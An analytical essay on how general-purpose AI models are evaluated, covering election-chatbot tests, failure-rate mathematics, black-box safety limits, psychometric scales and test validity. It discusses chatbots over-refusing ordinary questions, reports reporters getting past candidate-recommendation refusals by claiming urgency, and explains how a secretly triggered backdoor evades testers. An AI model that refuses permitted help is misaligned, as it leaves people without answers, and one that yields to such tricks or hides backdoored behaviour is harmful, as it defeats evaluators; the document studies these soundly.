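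Refusals complicate the ranking, because a chatbot that declines to answer can't give a wrong date. The researchers also asked four questions in Spanish, and 32 percent of those attempts ended in a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14 percent in English. Suppose one chatbot answers 100 questions and gets ten wrong, while another declines 30 and gets two of the other 70 wrong. The second makes fewer mistakes but gives 68 correct answers, while the first gives 90. Which chatbot serves voters better depends on whether people who get no answer then ask the election office.

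McQue (2026) reported the test for the American broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* and asked the companies to comment. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes their replies. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers on elections. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said the researchers had run part of the test through its programming interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit answered that it had internally compared results obtained with and without the interface and found them similar. Anthropic's objection is fair in principle, since voters use the whole system and not the model alone, but the nonprofit's comparison, if sound, makes it much weaker here.

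Other tests from the same year show how much a verdict can depend on the criteria. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the firm Forum AI found that four chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90 percent of the time, while nearly 36 percent contained a factual error. A reader who cares only about facts would use the lower figure, while one who also wants balanced sources would use the higher. Nix's *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (2026) describes a different study, in which nearly a third of the answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. An incomplete answer can be accurate, so that evaluator required more than Dewey Digital did when it checked stated facts.

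The voting test produced a clear ranking because the researchers had picked one group of people and one need. To judge Claude as a whole, an evaluator would have to weigh a wrong registration deadline against a repaired program and a well-translated letter. All three matter to somebody, but people's needs don't determine how much each result should count, so the evaluator faces the synthesis problem again.

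### Harms that are unwelcome in almost any use

Another approach is to look for harm instead of merit. Von Wright noticed that English speakers call a deaf watchdog "poor" but call one that bites the family "bad", however well it guards the house. "Poor" means that the thing serves its purpose badly, while "bad" means that it has unwanted features separate from that purpose. A hammer that drives nails efficiently can still be bad because it damages the wood.

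An evaluator can often test a general-purpose model for harmful behavior before she knows what would count as poor performance. Hospitals, parcel companies and novelists would all object to a model that deletes files without permission or passes one customer's secrets to another. Almost everyone would object to one that helps a novice make a biological weapon. The evaluator can list such harms and rank models by how often they cause each one, or set a threshold for passing. This is probably the best standard available before anyone knows how a model will be used, and tests for dangerous capabilities are based on it.

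Testing a model against a list of harms can't show that the model is any good. A model that refuses every request would pass all the tests unless the list also includes the harm of leaving people without help, which varies with what they wanted. Many of the other harms also depend on the use. Insecure code is a defect in a bank's software but useful material in a course on computer security. A false statement is a fault in a legal brief, but readers expect one from the villain of a story. An evaluator can list insecure code or falsehood as a harm in advance, but she often needs to know the use to tell whether a particular output is harmful.

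### General ability

If breadth is what makes a model general-purpose, an evaluator might measure breadth directly. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose this in place of tests that claim to measure intelligence. They define the generality of a model M as its expected performance over a task environment:

E(M) = average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(t) is the model's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability of each task. The definition doesn't require a permanent list of important tasks or a hidden quality called intelligence.

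The formula does require Q. Suppose one model scores 0.9 on programming and 0.6 on medical questions, and another scores 0.7 and 0.8. If half the tasks are programming and the rest are medical, both average 0.75. At 70 percent programming the first model leads by 0.81 to 0.73, and at 30 percent the second leads by 0.77 to 0.69. Dhar and colleagues ask evaluators to use a diverse and representative sample of tasks. If the result is meant to show how useful a model will be, the sample has to represent what people will use it for, so choosing Q still requires deciding on a purpose.

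Dhar and colleagues recognize that an average doesn't show whether a model fails only on trivial tasks or only on the hardest. They therefore plot success against difficulty and, following earlier work by José Hernández-Orallo and others, measure generality directly as one divided by the spread of the curve. A small spread means that the model succeeds on easier tasks and then declines cleanly. On its own, though, this number gives odd rankings. Their formula gives a generality of about 3.5 to a model that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, but only about 1.2 to one that solves every task up to difficulty 2, although the second model can do everything the first can and more. The measure may help a user predict where a model will start to fail, but a buyer would also want to know how much the model can do.

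*Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposes evaluating constructs instead of tasks. Constructs are the underlying abilities that psychologists infer from performance on many different test items. If a few such abilities explain how a model does on known tasks, evaluators might predict how it will do on tasks nobody foresaw, which would be very useful for testing a model before release. Dhar and colleagues doubt that intelligence is a single real quality. They also show that people comparing models directly don't always prefer the ones with higher scores on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles. Their evidence counts against a single intelligence score more than against the psychometric proposal, which allows for several abilities.

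Even a perfect measurement of an ability doesn't establish whether having more of it is good. Persuasiveness, for example, helps charities raise money but also helps fraudsters steal from pensioners. An evaluator could rank 20 models by persuasiveness without knowing anyone's purpose, but she couldn't say whether the models at the top were better or worse than those at the bottom.

### What people can do afterwards

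In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) would judge an AI system by its effect on the people who use it. They reviewed 28 cases in which systems did well on standard tests but disappointed in practice. One was a widely used hospital model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in internal validation, but it missed 67 percent of sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18 percent of patients.

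They define utility as the change in a person's ability to reach a goal because of using the system:

utility = capability after − capability before

Capability here is a set of indicators, such as the quality of decisions or how much a student remembers, and the evaluator has to name the person, the goal, the setting and the time. The "before" can be the person's ability before they used the system, or what they can do without help at the same moment. To see why the choice matters, suppose a student scores 60 on algebra before she starts using a chatbot, and three months later scores 85 with its help and 55 without it. The chatbot raises her score by 30 points while she is using it, but learning with it has lowered her unaided score by five.

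This is a better guide to merit than a score on puzzles, and it can rank two tutoring systems for the same students. But utility is undefined until someone specifies the person and the goal, so it can't rank two models in general. The definition also applies whether or not the goal is a decent one. A chatbot that makes a fraudster more efficient has positive utility for him, and the evaluation includes the harm only if someone lists his victims among the people affected. Mondal and Bhardwaj allow the weights to vary with the person and the setting. They warn that combining the indicators into one number can hide harm, but a regulator who has to make a yes-or-no decision will still need to combine them somehow.

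### Behavior documents as declared goals

Developers have begun to publish their own standards. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how each company wants its models to behave across many uses. These are declared goals, although much more general than "raise reading scores". An outsider can test a model against its developer's document and report where it falls short. Comparing two companies' models this way is harder, since a model may do better only because its developer promised less.

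Scriven's complaints about evaluation by goals apply here with little change. A goal may be too low, too high, or unrelated to what people need, so reaching or missing it may not show whether a result is good.

For its reporting on the midterms, NPR ran a small test of this kind, besides the one on voting rules, in which reporters gave five chatbots the profiles of a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter in New York races. According to Bot Mutiny, all five at first declined to recommend candidates. NPR got around most of the refusals by telling the chatbots that the user was in a hurry. After two or three prompts, every chatbot but Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, but none gave one to the independent. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, said that if there is a rule against recommending candidates, "it has to work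 every time".

OpenAI replied that the experiment was designed to draw out a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that Claude's two lists were responses to the criteria in the prompts, and that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01 percent of American conversations with Claude during a week in September. At that rate, 100 million conversations would still include 10,000 such requests.

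Both replies concern how common the behavior is, and Ahmed's remark concerns whether a rule holds, but none of them establishes whether a voter is worse off with a list of candidates who share her stated views. She may have wanted exactly that, or the list may be inaccurate or push her toward one party. A test against declared rules also works only if a company has declared some. NPR noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published policies for the midterms, while Microsoft and SpaceX, which makes the chatbot Grok, had not. Those two companies had no midterm policy to breach, yet the wrong deadlines given by Microsoft's Copilot could mislead a voter as badly as if there were one.

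### Why acceptable risk depends on use

The question "is this a good answer?" is incomplete until somebody says for whom, because the same answer can be good for one person and bad for another. Suppose a chatbot is asked how much of a common painkiller damages the liver and how the symptoms develop, and it gives exact figures. A nurse in an emergency department needs those figures quickly, and a vague suggestion to consult a doctor could harm her patient. If a distressed twelve-year-old types the same question, the figures could help him hurt himself, and a good answer would direct him to someone who can help. Von Wright allowed for judgments such as "better for children", and he thought they could be objectively true, as when a small handle suits small hands. The disagreement over the painkiller answer isn't a matter of taste either, since the nurse and the child need different things.

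Whether a frank answer is better than a guarded one depends on who is asking. Suppose that, compared with a guarded answer, a frank one gives each clinician one unit of benefit and does 200 units of harm to each child at risk. If 10,000 people ask, and 20 of them are children at risk and the rest clinicians, the benefit is 9,980 units and the harm is 4,000. If 100 are children at risk, the same answer from the same model produces 9,900 units of benefit and 20,000 of harm. The figure of 200 is a value judgment that people will dispute, but even if they agreed on it, the evaluator would need to know who was asking. A hospital can solve this problem for itself by giving only staff access, but that restriction is part of the hospital's system, not the model.

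Cancer patients accept side effects from chemotherapy that nobody would accept from a headache pill, because the benefit is so much larger. Similarly, an evaluator who measures only risk may be able to say that one AI model is more dangerous than another, but not whether either is worth the danger. To count the benefits, she has to look at how the models are used, because a model benefits no one until someone uses it.

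A government that sets an absolute limit on some harms still has to weigh the benefits people would lose. Such a limit is reasonable for help with a pathogen that could kill millions, because ordinary benefits such as better letters and faster programming are very unlikely to outweigh that harm. But a limit of zero risk would rule out biology textbooks as well as AI models, and choosing a higher limit requires at least a rough judgment about what people would lose under a stricter one. For more ordinary harms, such as a wrong dose or a missed deadline, the judgment has to be much more precise.

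Judging a result also means comparing it with what people would do otherwise. In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reported that chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that the results should be compared with existing search tools, which were never perfectly useful or neutral. The 5.9 percent of voting answers that could mislead need a similar comparison. A voter who would otherwise have phoned the county election office is probably worse off asking a chatbot, while one who would have relied on a half-remembered date from the last election may well be better off.

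## Which test situations can stand for an unknown use

Even if everyone agrees on which answers count as failures, an evaluator can't say how often a model fails until she knows what people will ask it. She needs an input distribution, meaning how often each kind of situation occurs. A company with one use in mind can estimate that distribution from its records. The evaluator of a general-purpose model has to guess it, do without it, or find a way to add it later.

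### Why a failure rate depends on the mix

The expected failure rate of a model M under an input distribution D is the same kind of average as Dhar and colleagues' measure of generality, but of failures:

R(M, D) = sum over all situations s of D(s) × f(M, s)

Here D(s) is the share of inputs that belong to situation s, and f(M, s) is the model's probability of failure there. The sum cannot be computed without D. An evaluator who reports only "a failure rate of 0.4 percent" has still used a distribution, namely the mix of questions in her test set.

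Two hypothetical models receive only coding requests and messages from people in distress. Model A fails on 0.1 percent of the coding requests and 2 percent of the messages from people in distress, while model B fails on 0.5 percent of both. If x is the share of messages that come from people in distress, A fails on 0.1 + 1.9x percent of all messages and B fails on 0.5 percent.

| Share of distress messages | Model A fails on | Model B fails on |
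|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.119% | 0.5% |
| about 21% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1.05% | 0.5% |

A is about four times as safe as B for a software firm, but half as safe for a service where half of the messages come from people in distress. Some comparisons hold under any mix of requests. For example, a model that failed on 0.05 percent of coding requests and 0.4 percent of distress messages would always be safer than both A and B.

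Scores on real tests also depend on the mix of questions. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) compares one small model's results on several tests of mathematical reasoning. The model got 90.5 percent on GSM8K, a set of fairly easy problems, and 13.3 percent on the hard version of OlymMATH. It would score about 83 percent on a test with nine GSM8K problems for every hard OlymMATH problem, and about 52 percent on an even split.

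### Ranking by the worst situation

An evaluator who doesn't know the mix can instead compare the models in their worst situations. A's worst rate is 2 percent and B's is 0.5 percent, so B is better on this comparison whatever people ask. This protects people in distress, because the bad answers they receive would have little effect on an average taken mostly from programmers' questions.

The worst-case rule protects people in distress but can allow many more failures on coding requests. Suppose the software firm's staff send a million messages, 1 percent of them from people in distress. A gives about 200 bad answers to people in distress and 990 to coding requests, while B gives 50 and 4,950. Choosing B therefore avoids 150 bad answers to people in distress but adds 3,960 coding failures, or about 26 for each bad answer avoided. Many people would think that worthwhile. But the rule would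 also choose B if only one message in 100,000 came from somebody in distress, and B would then add about 27,000 coding failures for each bad answer avoided.

The result also depends on how finely the evaluator divides the situations. If she separates distress messages by language, she may find that A fails on 10 percent of those in Polish. If she keeps dividing until each situation is a single message, each model will probably have at least one message it always fails on, and all the models will tie. So she can rank models by their worst case without knowing how common each situation is, but she still has to decide which situations to list and run enough tests in each to measure the failure rate.

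### From clean tests to a limit in use

Testers often see no failures, but this doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is r, then n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − r)^n. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of r at which this probability falls to 5 percent. For small r, (1 − r)^n is close to e^(−rn), so at the limit rn is about ln 20, or roughly 3, and r is about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence that the model fails on less than 0.1 percent of inputs like those tested.

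To carry this limit over to actual use, she needs to know how different the use can be. Let T be the distribution of situations in testing and U the distribution in use, and suppose that no situation is more than k times as common in use as in testing, so that U(s) ≤ k × T(s) for every s. Then:

R(M, U) = sum of U(s) × f(M, s) ≤ k × sum of T(s) × f(M, s) = k × R(M, T)

The upper limit in use is therefore k times the limit from testing, or about 3k/n. With 3,000 tests without a failure and k = 50, the upper limit in use is about 5 percent.

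The limit grows so much because the tests include few of the messages that are common in use. If 1 percent of the tests are distress messages and half of the messages in use are, then k is 50. Only about 30 of the 3,000 tests are distress messages, and 30 clean tests can't rule out a failure rate of about 10 percent on such messages. Since they make up half of the use, the overall failure rate could be about 5 percent. To bring the limit back to 0.1 percent with the same mix of tests, the evaluator would need 150,000 clean tests. If she had known about the use and drawn half her tests from distress messages, 3,000 would have been enough.

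The bound requires a figure for k, and a declared use makes it possible to estimate one. The parcel company can draw its tests from last year's customer messages. If it expects no kind of message to become more than three times as common, even at Christmas, then k is 3, and 3,000 clean tests give a limit of 0.3 percent. The laboratory that built the model can't estimate k for the model in general, because one customer may use it to sort invoices and another to run a crisis line where nearly every message comes from somebody in distress. If some customer's users send a kind of message that the laboratory never tested, no finite k is large enough, and the bound is useless.

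A declaration doesn't make users comply, though. The parcel company's customers will keep asking about insulin unless the company filters out those questions or passes them to a person, and it can check its estimate of k only against records of actual use. Deliberate misuse is worse, because people who profit from a failure shift the distribution toward it, so a k estimated from ordinary customers doesn't cover them. Suppose one test message in 100,000 came from somebody falsely claiming to work for the company, and the assistant happened to refuse in the tests. If customers then discover that the trick often works and share it online, such messages could rise to one in a hundred, which makes k at least 1,000.

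Another way to carry a result over works better when the tests have gaps. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers an evaluator who has only a stand-in for the real distribution. If she would have to change at most a share τ of the stand-in's cases to match real use, the mismatch throws off her estimate of the failure rate by at most τ. For example, if 2 percent of customers' messages are of kinds that the parcel company never tested, and the rest match its tests, the untested messages throw off the estimate by at most 2 percentage points. The company again needs to know something about use, in this case the share of untested messages.

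### How wrong an outside tester can be

The transfer bound gives the most that can go wrong. Srivastava's main theorem concerns the least that can go wrong in a bad case, for an evaluator who sees only a model's outputs and can't look inside it. The theorem compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves differently only on certain inputs, called triggers. It makes these assumptions:

- Triggers make up at most a share ε of test inputs, but at least a larger share δ of inputs in use.
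- On every other input, the unsafe model's outputs are identical to the safe model's.
- On a trigger, the two models' outputs never coincide, so a single one would give the unsafe model away.
- The evaluator draws m independent inputs from the test distribution and has no access to the distribution in use.

Write L for how much worse the unsafe model's average result is on triggers than on other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Whatever method the evaluator uses to estimate the risk in use, her expected error for at least one of the two models satisfies:

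expected error ≥ (δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

With probability (1 − ε)^m, the evaluator meets no trigger, and her results are exactly what the safe model would have produced. In that case she has to give the same estimate for both models, although their true risks differ by at least δL, so she must be wrong about at least one of them. If the expected number of triggers, mε, is at most 1/6, the error is at least 5δL/24.

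Suppose triggers make up one in 10,000 test inputs and 20 percent of inputs in use, and the unsafe model always fails on them. After 1,000 tests, the expected error is at least 4.5 percentage points for one of the models. Running more tests eventually reduces this error. Srivastava calculates that when one test input in 1,000 is a trigger, an evaluator needs 2,996 tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, which agrees with the 3/n rule.

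The paper's two everyday examples make the problem look common, but they probably don't satisfy the theorem's second assumption, which rules out any warning signs in testing. A self-driving car may be tested in little snow and then be used where it snows constantly, and a chat model may receive few abusive messages in testing and many from certain users. Both cases involve a large gap between ε and δ. But a car that crashes in deep snow would probably also brake late in sleet, and a tester could notice this. Srivastava acknowledges that the proofs use worst-case models and that the results don't imply that typical trained models behave like them.

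The theorem also assumes an evaluator who takes inputs as the test distribution supplies them, whereas safety testers usually search for inputs that cause failures. For an evaluator who chooses each input based on earlier answers, Srivastava proves a much weaker lower bound on the worst-case error, (εL / 4) × (1 − mε). With the same figures as before, that is about 0.002 percentage points. The bound contains ε instead of δ because the proof places the triggers at random, which on average makes them as rare in use as in testing.

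Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a case in which a model poses a large risk in use even though the evaluator can search for failures. Whoever deploys the model holds a secret key for making triggers and puts one in every input, while the evaluator has no practical way to find any. This case represents a planted back door reasonably well, but it poorly represents a company that uses a chat model for something its developer didn't expect. Examining the model's internals can in principle avoid this problem, but the method Srivastava analyzes still needs a sample of inputs from actual use.

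### When the same words come from different people

Two people can send identical messages and need different answers, like the nurse and the twelve-year-old who asked about painkillers. An evaluator's representative set of messages can therefore still misrepresent the people who send them. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tried to measure how much this matters for advice on health and money.

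The researchers collected about 2,700 Reddit posts, used language models to turn the ones asking for advice into general questions, and kept six questions on each of eight themes, such as debt and weight loss. The questions revealed nothing about the person asking. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions. People who reported professional experience in health care or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, describing each by 14 factors, including income, debt, health and family situation. The researchers kept three profiles per level for each theme.

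Another language model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). It rated each answer twice, once without information about who had asked and once with a client's profile. The ranges below span the three models' average scores.

| What the rater knew | Money advice | Health advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 4.62–5.04 | 4.98–5.08 |
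| Low-vulnerability user | 5.36–5.76 | 5.12–5.36 |
| Medium-vulnerability user | 4.36–4.90 | 4.01–4.54 |
| High-vulnerability user | 2.86–3.22 | 2.82–3.03 |

On this scale, 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". One profile was of a 17-year-old who had recently regained a healthy weight after anorexia. She asked how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The answer was to weigh herself once or twice a week, measure her waist and eat fewer calories than she burned, with eating disorders mentioned only in the last line. This is ordinary advice for most adults, but it could cause her to relapse.

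Another case is less convincing. A delivery driver with $3,500 of credit card debt asked whether to save or invest a small inheritance, and the suggestion in the answer was to put it in a savings account while he decided. Kempermann and colleagues object that his debt costs over 20 percent a year while savings earn about 4 percent. But at 20 percent, keeping $3,500 in savings for a month would cost him a net $47 or so, and the next step in the answer was to pay off credit cards.

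People can also mention their circumstances when they ask. In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the user to each question. They chose facts that professionals considered relevant or that ordinary users said they would disclose, and the two lists were very similar. With five relevant facts, the gap between the two ratings for highly vulnerable users shrank from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9 for money advice. For health advice, it fell from 2.2 to 1.4 points for Claude and from 2.1 to 1.3 for Gemini. Kempermann and colleagues describe the impact of disclosure as minimal. They are right that the gap didn't close, but their description seems too pessimistic for money advice, where the gap more than halved.

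The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, partly because nobody checked o3's ratings against those of human experts. The instructions for rating with a profile also allowed o3 to score one point lower for highly vulnerable users and one point higher for users with low vulnerability, while the instructions for rating without a profile included no such adjustment. This difference alone could explain the rise for low-vulnerability users, which was at most about 0.7 points, but not the whole drop for highly vulnerable users, which was between 1.8 and 2.2 points.

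If the scores are roughly right, the safety of the same set of answers depends on the mix of users. GPT-5's money advice scored 5.76 for users with low vulnerability and 3.22 for those with high vulnerability. If one user in ten is highly vulnerable and the rest have low vulnerability, the average is about 5.5, and if half are highly vulnerable it is about 4.5. o3's rating without a profile, 5.04, would be correct if about 28 percent were highly vulnerable, but o3 had no information about that share. The share can't be estimated from the study either, because it used equal numbers of profiles at each level, which don't represent any real population.

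### Testing widely and reporting separately

An evaluator who can't predict the use might test as many tasks as possible. This makes it less likely that the tests omit a situation entirely, which would make k infinite. But it doesn't determine how much weight each task should get, and a collection of tests can be less varied than it looks. Zhou and colleagues examined 20 benchmarks and found that MedCalcBench, which is meant to measure medical calculation, mostly measured whether a model could pick out the necessary information from a text.

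Whether test results carry over to quite different tasks is partly an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. Many new uses of language models involve agents, which use tools to carry out many steps instead of answering a single question. *APTBench* (2025) found that models' early scores on general knowledge, mathematics and coding tests were poor predictors of how the finished models performed as agents. *PACE* (2026), however, argues that an agent repairing software needs to plan, write code and check it, and that cheaper tests already measure each of these skills.

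These findings are compatible because the early scores came from models that had not yet been trained as assistants. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) also had some success in predicting which coding tasks an agent would complete, including for agents and benchmarks not used to fit the predictor. But good predictions from one kind of programming to another are weak evidence that an evaluator could predict how the same model would answer somebody in distress.

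A more modest approach is to publish a separate failure rate for each situation and let customers weight the rates by their own use. The laboratory would report that Model A fails on 0.1 percent of coding requests and 2 percent of distress messages. The software firm and the crisis line could then each calculate their own overall rate without telling the laboratory their plans. This seems clearly better than a single average, because the laboratory no longer has to choose one mix of situations for all customers.

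Separate reporting requires separate tests for each situation. To put a limit of 0.1 percent on the failure rate in each of 100 situations, the laboratory would need about 300,000 tests without a failure. Separate reporting also works only if the model fails about equally often on everything within a category. "Questions about losing weight" would be a sensible category in most reports, yet it includes both the recovering 17-year-old and a healthy adult. Kempermann and colleagues recommend also reporting results by users' vulnerability, which would catch this difference but multiply the number of categories. They acknowledge that it may be impossible to cover the vast number of combinations of users and situations.

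### Predicting tasks nobody has tested

Zhou and colleagues tried a method from psychometrics, predicting results on unforeseen tasks from underlying abilities. To do this, they described tasks and models on the same scales. They defined 18 scales, covering abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge such as natural science, and other sources of difficulty such as the length of a problem. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more". GPT-4o then rated how much 16,108 test questions demanded on each scale. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

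The researchers gave the questions to 15 language models. For each model and scale, they fitted a curve of success rate against level of demand. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. For example, the small model that did badly on the hard OlymMATH problems has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical GSM8K problem demands only levels 2 and 1 on these scales, while the hard OlymMATH problems demand about 4 or 5, so it is not surprising that the model scored 90.5 percent on GSM8K and 13.3 percent on the hard problems.

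For each model, the researchers trained a separate predictor that takes a question's ratings and estimates the probability that the model will answer correctly. They measured the predictors by AUROC, which is the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen question the model got right a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1. The alternative in the table below is a language model they trained to predict success directly from the question's text.

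| Questions to predict | Predictor using the 18 scales | Language model reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 |

A model's average score alone gives 0.5, because it assigns every question the same chance of success. The ability scales are therefore an advance, and they help most on the least familiar tasks. But 0.75 still means the predictor puts the two questions in the wrong order about one time in four.

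The results for individual models are less even. In the preprint of the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) report that on unfamiliar benchmarks the figure fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, the strongest model they tested. They attribute such drops to missing combinations of demands in their questions and a shortage of very hard questions. If they are right, more varied and harder questions should help, but newer models are stronger, so the questions will have to keep getting harder.

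To the formula for the expected failure rate, an ability profile contributes an estimate of f(M, s), the chance of failure in a situation that nobody has tested, but not D(s), how common the situation will be. A customer can add D(s) later. The parcel company could take 500 old messages, rate their demands, predict the chance of success on each and average the results. Running the assistant on those messages might work better, but then somebody would have to grade the answers. The prediction is useful mainly when grading is expensive, or when the company wants to choose among many models before testing any of them.

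The predictions are far too coarse for rare failures. On unfamiliar benchmarks, predicted and actual success rates differed by about 4 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough to distinguish a model with a 60 percent success rate from one with an 80 percent success rate, but not to support a claim that a model fails on less than 0.1 percent of distress messages. The scales also measure capabilities, whereas many safety failures depend on a model's propensities.

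Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, extend the approach to propensities. More ability never hurts in their model, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. If θ is the strength of the propensity and a task suits values between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂, the probability of success is:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − b₁)) × σ(a(b₂ − θ))

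The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, a sets how sharply success falls off near the limits, and A scales the resulting hill-shaped curve so that its peak is 1. One example offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The average winnings are $10, $15 and $5, so a very cautious model and a reckless one both choose badly.

In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) used instructions to push six families of language models toward or away from four propensities, including risk aversion and a readiness to answer without knowing. Propensities estimated on one set of questions predicted behavior on others, and combining them with abilities gave better predictions than either alone. They attribute the gain to the readiness to answer without knowing, on tests such as one where the supplied passage didn't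 contain the answers to half the questions. On other tasks, a given propensity could be completely irrelevant.

Romero and colleagues have since published questions and scales for 28 propensities, among them altruism, conformity and need for power. So far they have checked only whether one language model, when rating the questions, recovers the limits that another used to write them. On a seven-level scale, its limits matched exactly for 30.5 percent of the questions and were within one level at both ends for 83.2 percent. This check doesn't measure any model's propensities, so it gives no evidence that the larger set predicts behavior in new situations.

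Each of these questions also needs a correct answer, which Romero and colleagues define as the action that fits the question's stated objective. In the choice between gambles, the objective is to win the most money on average. A person who will lose her home tonight unless she finds $500 should take the 1 percent chance, but a model that advised her to do so would fail the test.

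## What a test score can support: validity and intended use

Suppose a laboratory sends a chat model 1,000 harmful requests and the model refuses 970 of them. The laboratory could report this as the result of one test, offer it as evidence that the model is safe, or treat it as a reason to release the model. These claims need different amounts of evidence. Specialists in educational and psychological testing have long debated how a score can support a claim, a subject they call validity.

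### Whether validity belongs to the test

Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, quotes the joint standards of three American professional associations, which define validity as the degree to which "evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses". On this definition, nobody can judge whether an algebra test is valid until someone specifies what its scores are supposed to mean and how people will use them.

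The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in 1989, and again in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores and not to the test. He warned that a test can leave out part of what it should measure or pick up something irrelevant. What counts as irrelevant may depend on the use. Messick considered a test of subject knowledge that also demands a lot of reading. If a teacher wants to know how much physics her pupils have learned, the reading is a source of error. But if a college wants to predict who will cope with a course that requires both physics and reading, the same wordy questions may improve the prediction.

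Michael Kane turned this view into a working method, which he set out at length in 2013. The evaluator writes down every inference between the test and the final conclusion, then checks the assumptions behind each one. One of Kane's examples was a test for placing students in either remedial algebra or calculus, and it shows the four main steps:

- **Scoring:** the marks reflect how good the answers were.
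- **Generalization:** a student would do about as well on another set of questions of the same kind.
- **Extrapolation:** students who do well on the questions can also handle the algebra that comes up in a calculus course.
- **Decision:** students with low marks should take remedial algebra, which makes sense only if the remedial course helps them.

Kane compared the steps to the spans of a bridge, because no one can cross if one span fails. Messick noticed that Kane had not examined whether strength in some algebra skills should make up for weakness in others, which is Scriven's synthesis problem again.

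The psychologist Denny Borsboom and his colleagues think this approach overcomplicates a simple idea. *Validity and Truth* (Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, 2017) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute if it is true that its scores measure that attribute. Finding out whether this is true is a separate task, called validation. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives two conditions for validity. The attribute has to exist, and differences in it have to cause differences in the results. A thermometer meets both conditions whether it is used to check for a fever or to cook meat, so on this account a test can be valid without a specified use.

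The causal account also shows that a test can be flawed regardless of how its score is used. If the chat model refuses any message that contains the word "bomb", its refusals reflect a sensitivity to vocabulary, so the test is a poor measure of caution about harm.

The account is less simple than it looks because people disagree about what measurement is. *Validity and Truth* shows that one respectable theory of measurement makes nearly all psychological tests invalid, while another makes every test valid, but only as a measure of its own expected score. Borsboom and colleagues conclude, to their surprise, that conventions and values help determine what validity means. Still, choosing a theory of measurement is different from choosing a use for the test.

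In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek (2015) argues that the word "validity" has covered two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether people should use it in a given way. Keeping them apart seems sensible, because a parent can't learn from an accurate thermometer what temperature warrants calling a doctor, and nothing in Borsboom's account suggests that they should be able to.

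### Conditions for an inference from a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) applies Kane's method to machine learning. It treats Kane's account of validity, which describes how to justify a conclusion, as complementary to Borsboom's, which describes what it is for a test to measure something. In the paper's procedure, researchers state the inference they want to draw, list the conditions that would make it valid, collect evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports.

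Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this to ImageNet, a collection of labeled pictures that researchers long used to measure progress in image recognition. When another team rebuilt the test set by the original method, models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new pictures but stayed in the same order. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude only that ImageNet scores are good evidence about which model is better at classifying images, but poor evidence about how often a model will be right elsewhere. A ranking is enough for tracking progress, but a laboratory deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how often it will be right.

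Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes a related framework, *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen et al., 2025). It also maps measurements to particular claims, and it allows for cases where the people making a claim did not take the measurement. Such cases are common with safety scores. For example, a laboratory may publish a refusal rate with careful qualifications, and a company may then advertise a product built on the model as safe.

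### One refusal rate and two decisions

The laboratory might want to use its 97 percent refusal rate to decide both whether to release a public chatbot and whether to let an agent built on the same model work with the company's own files.

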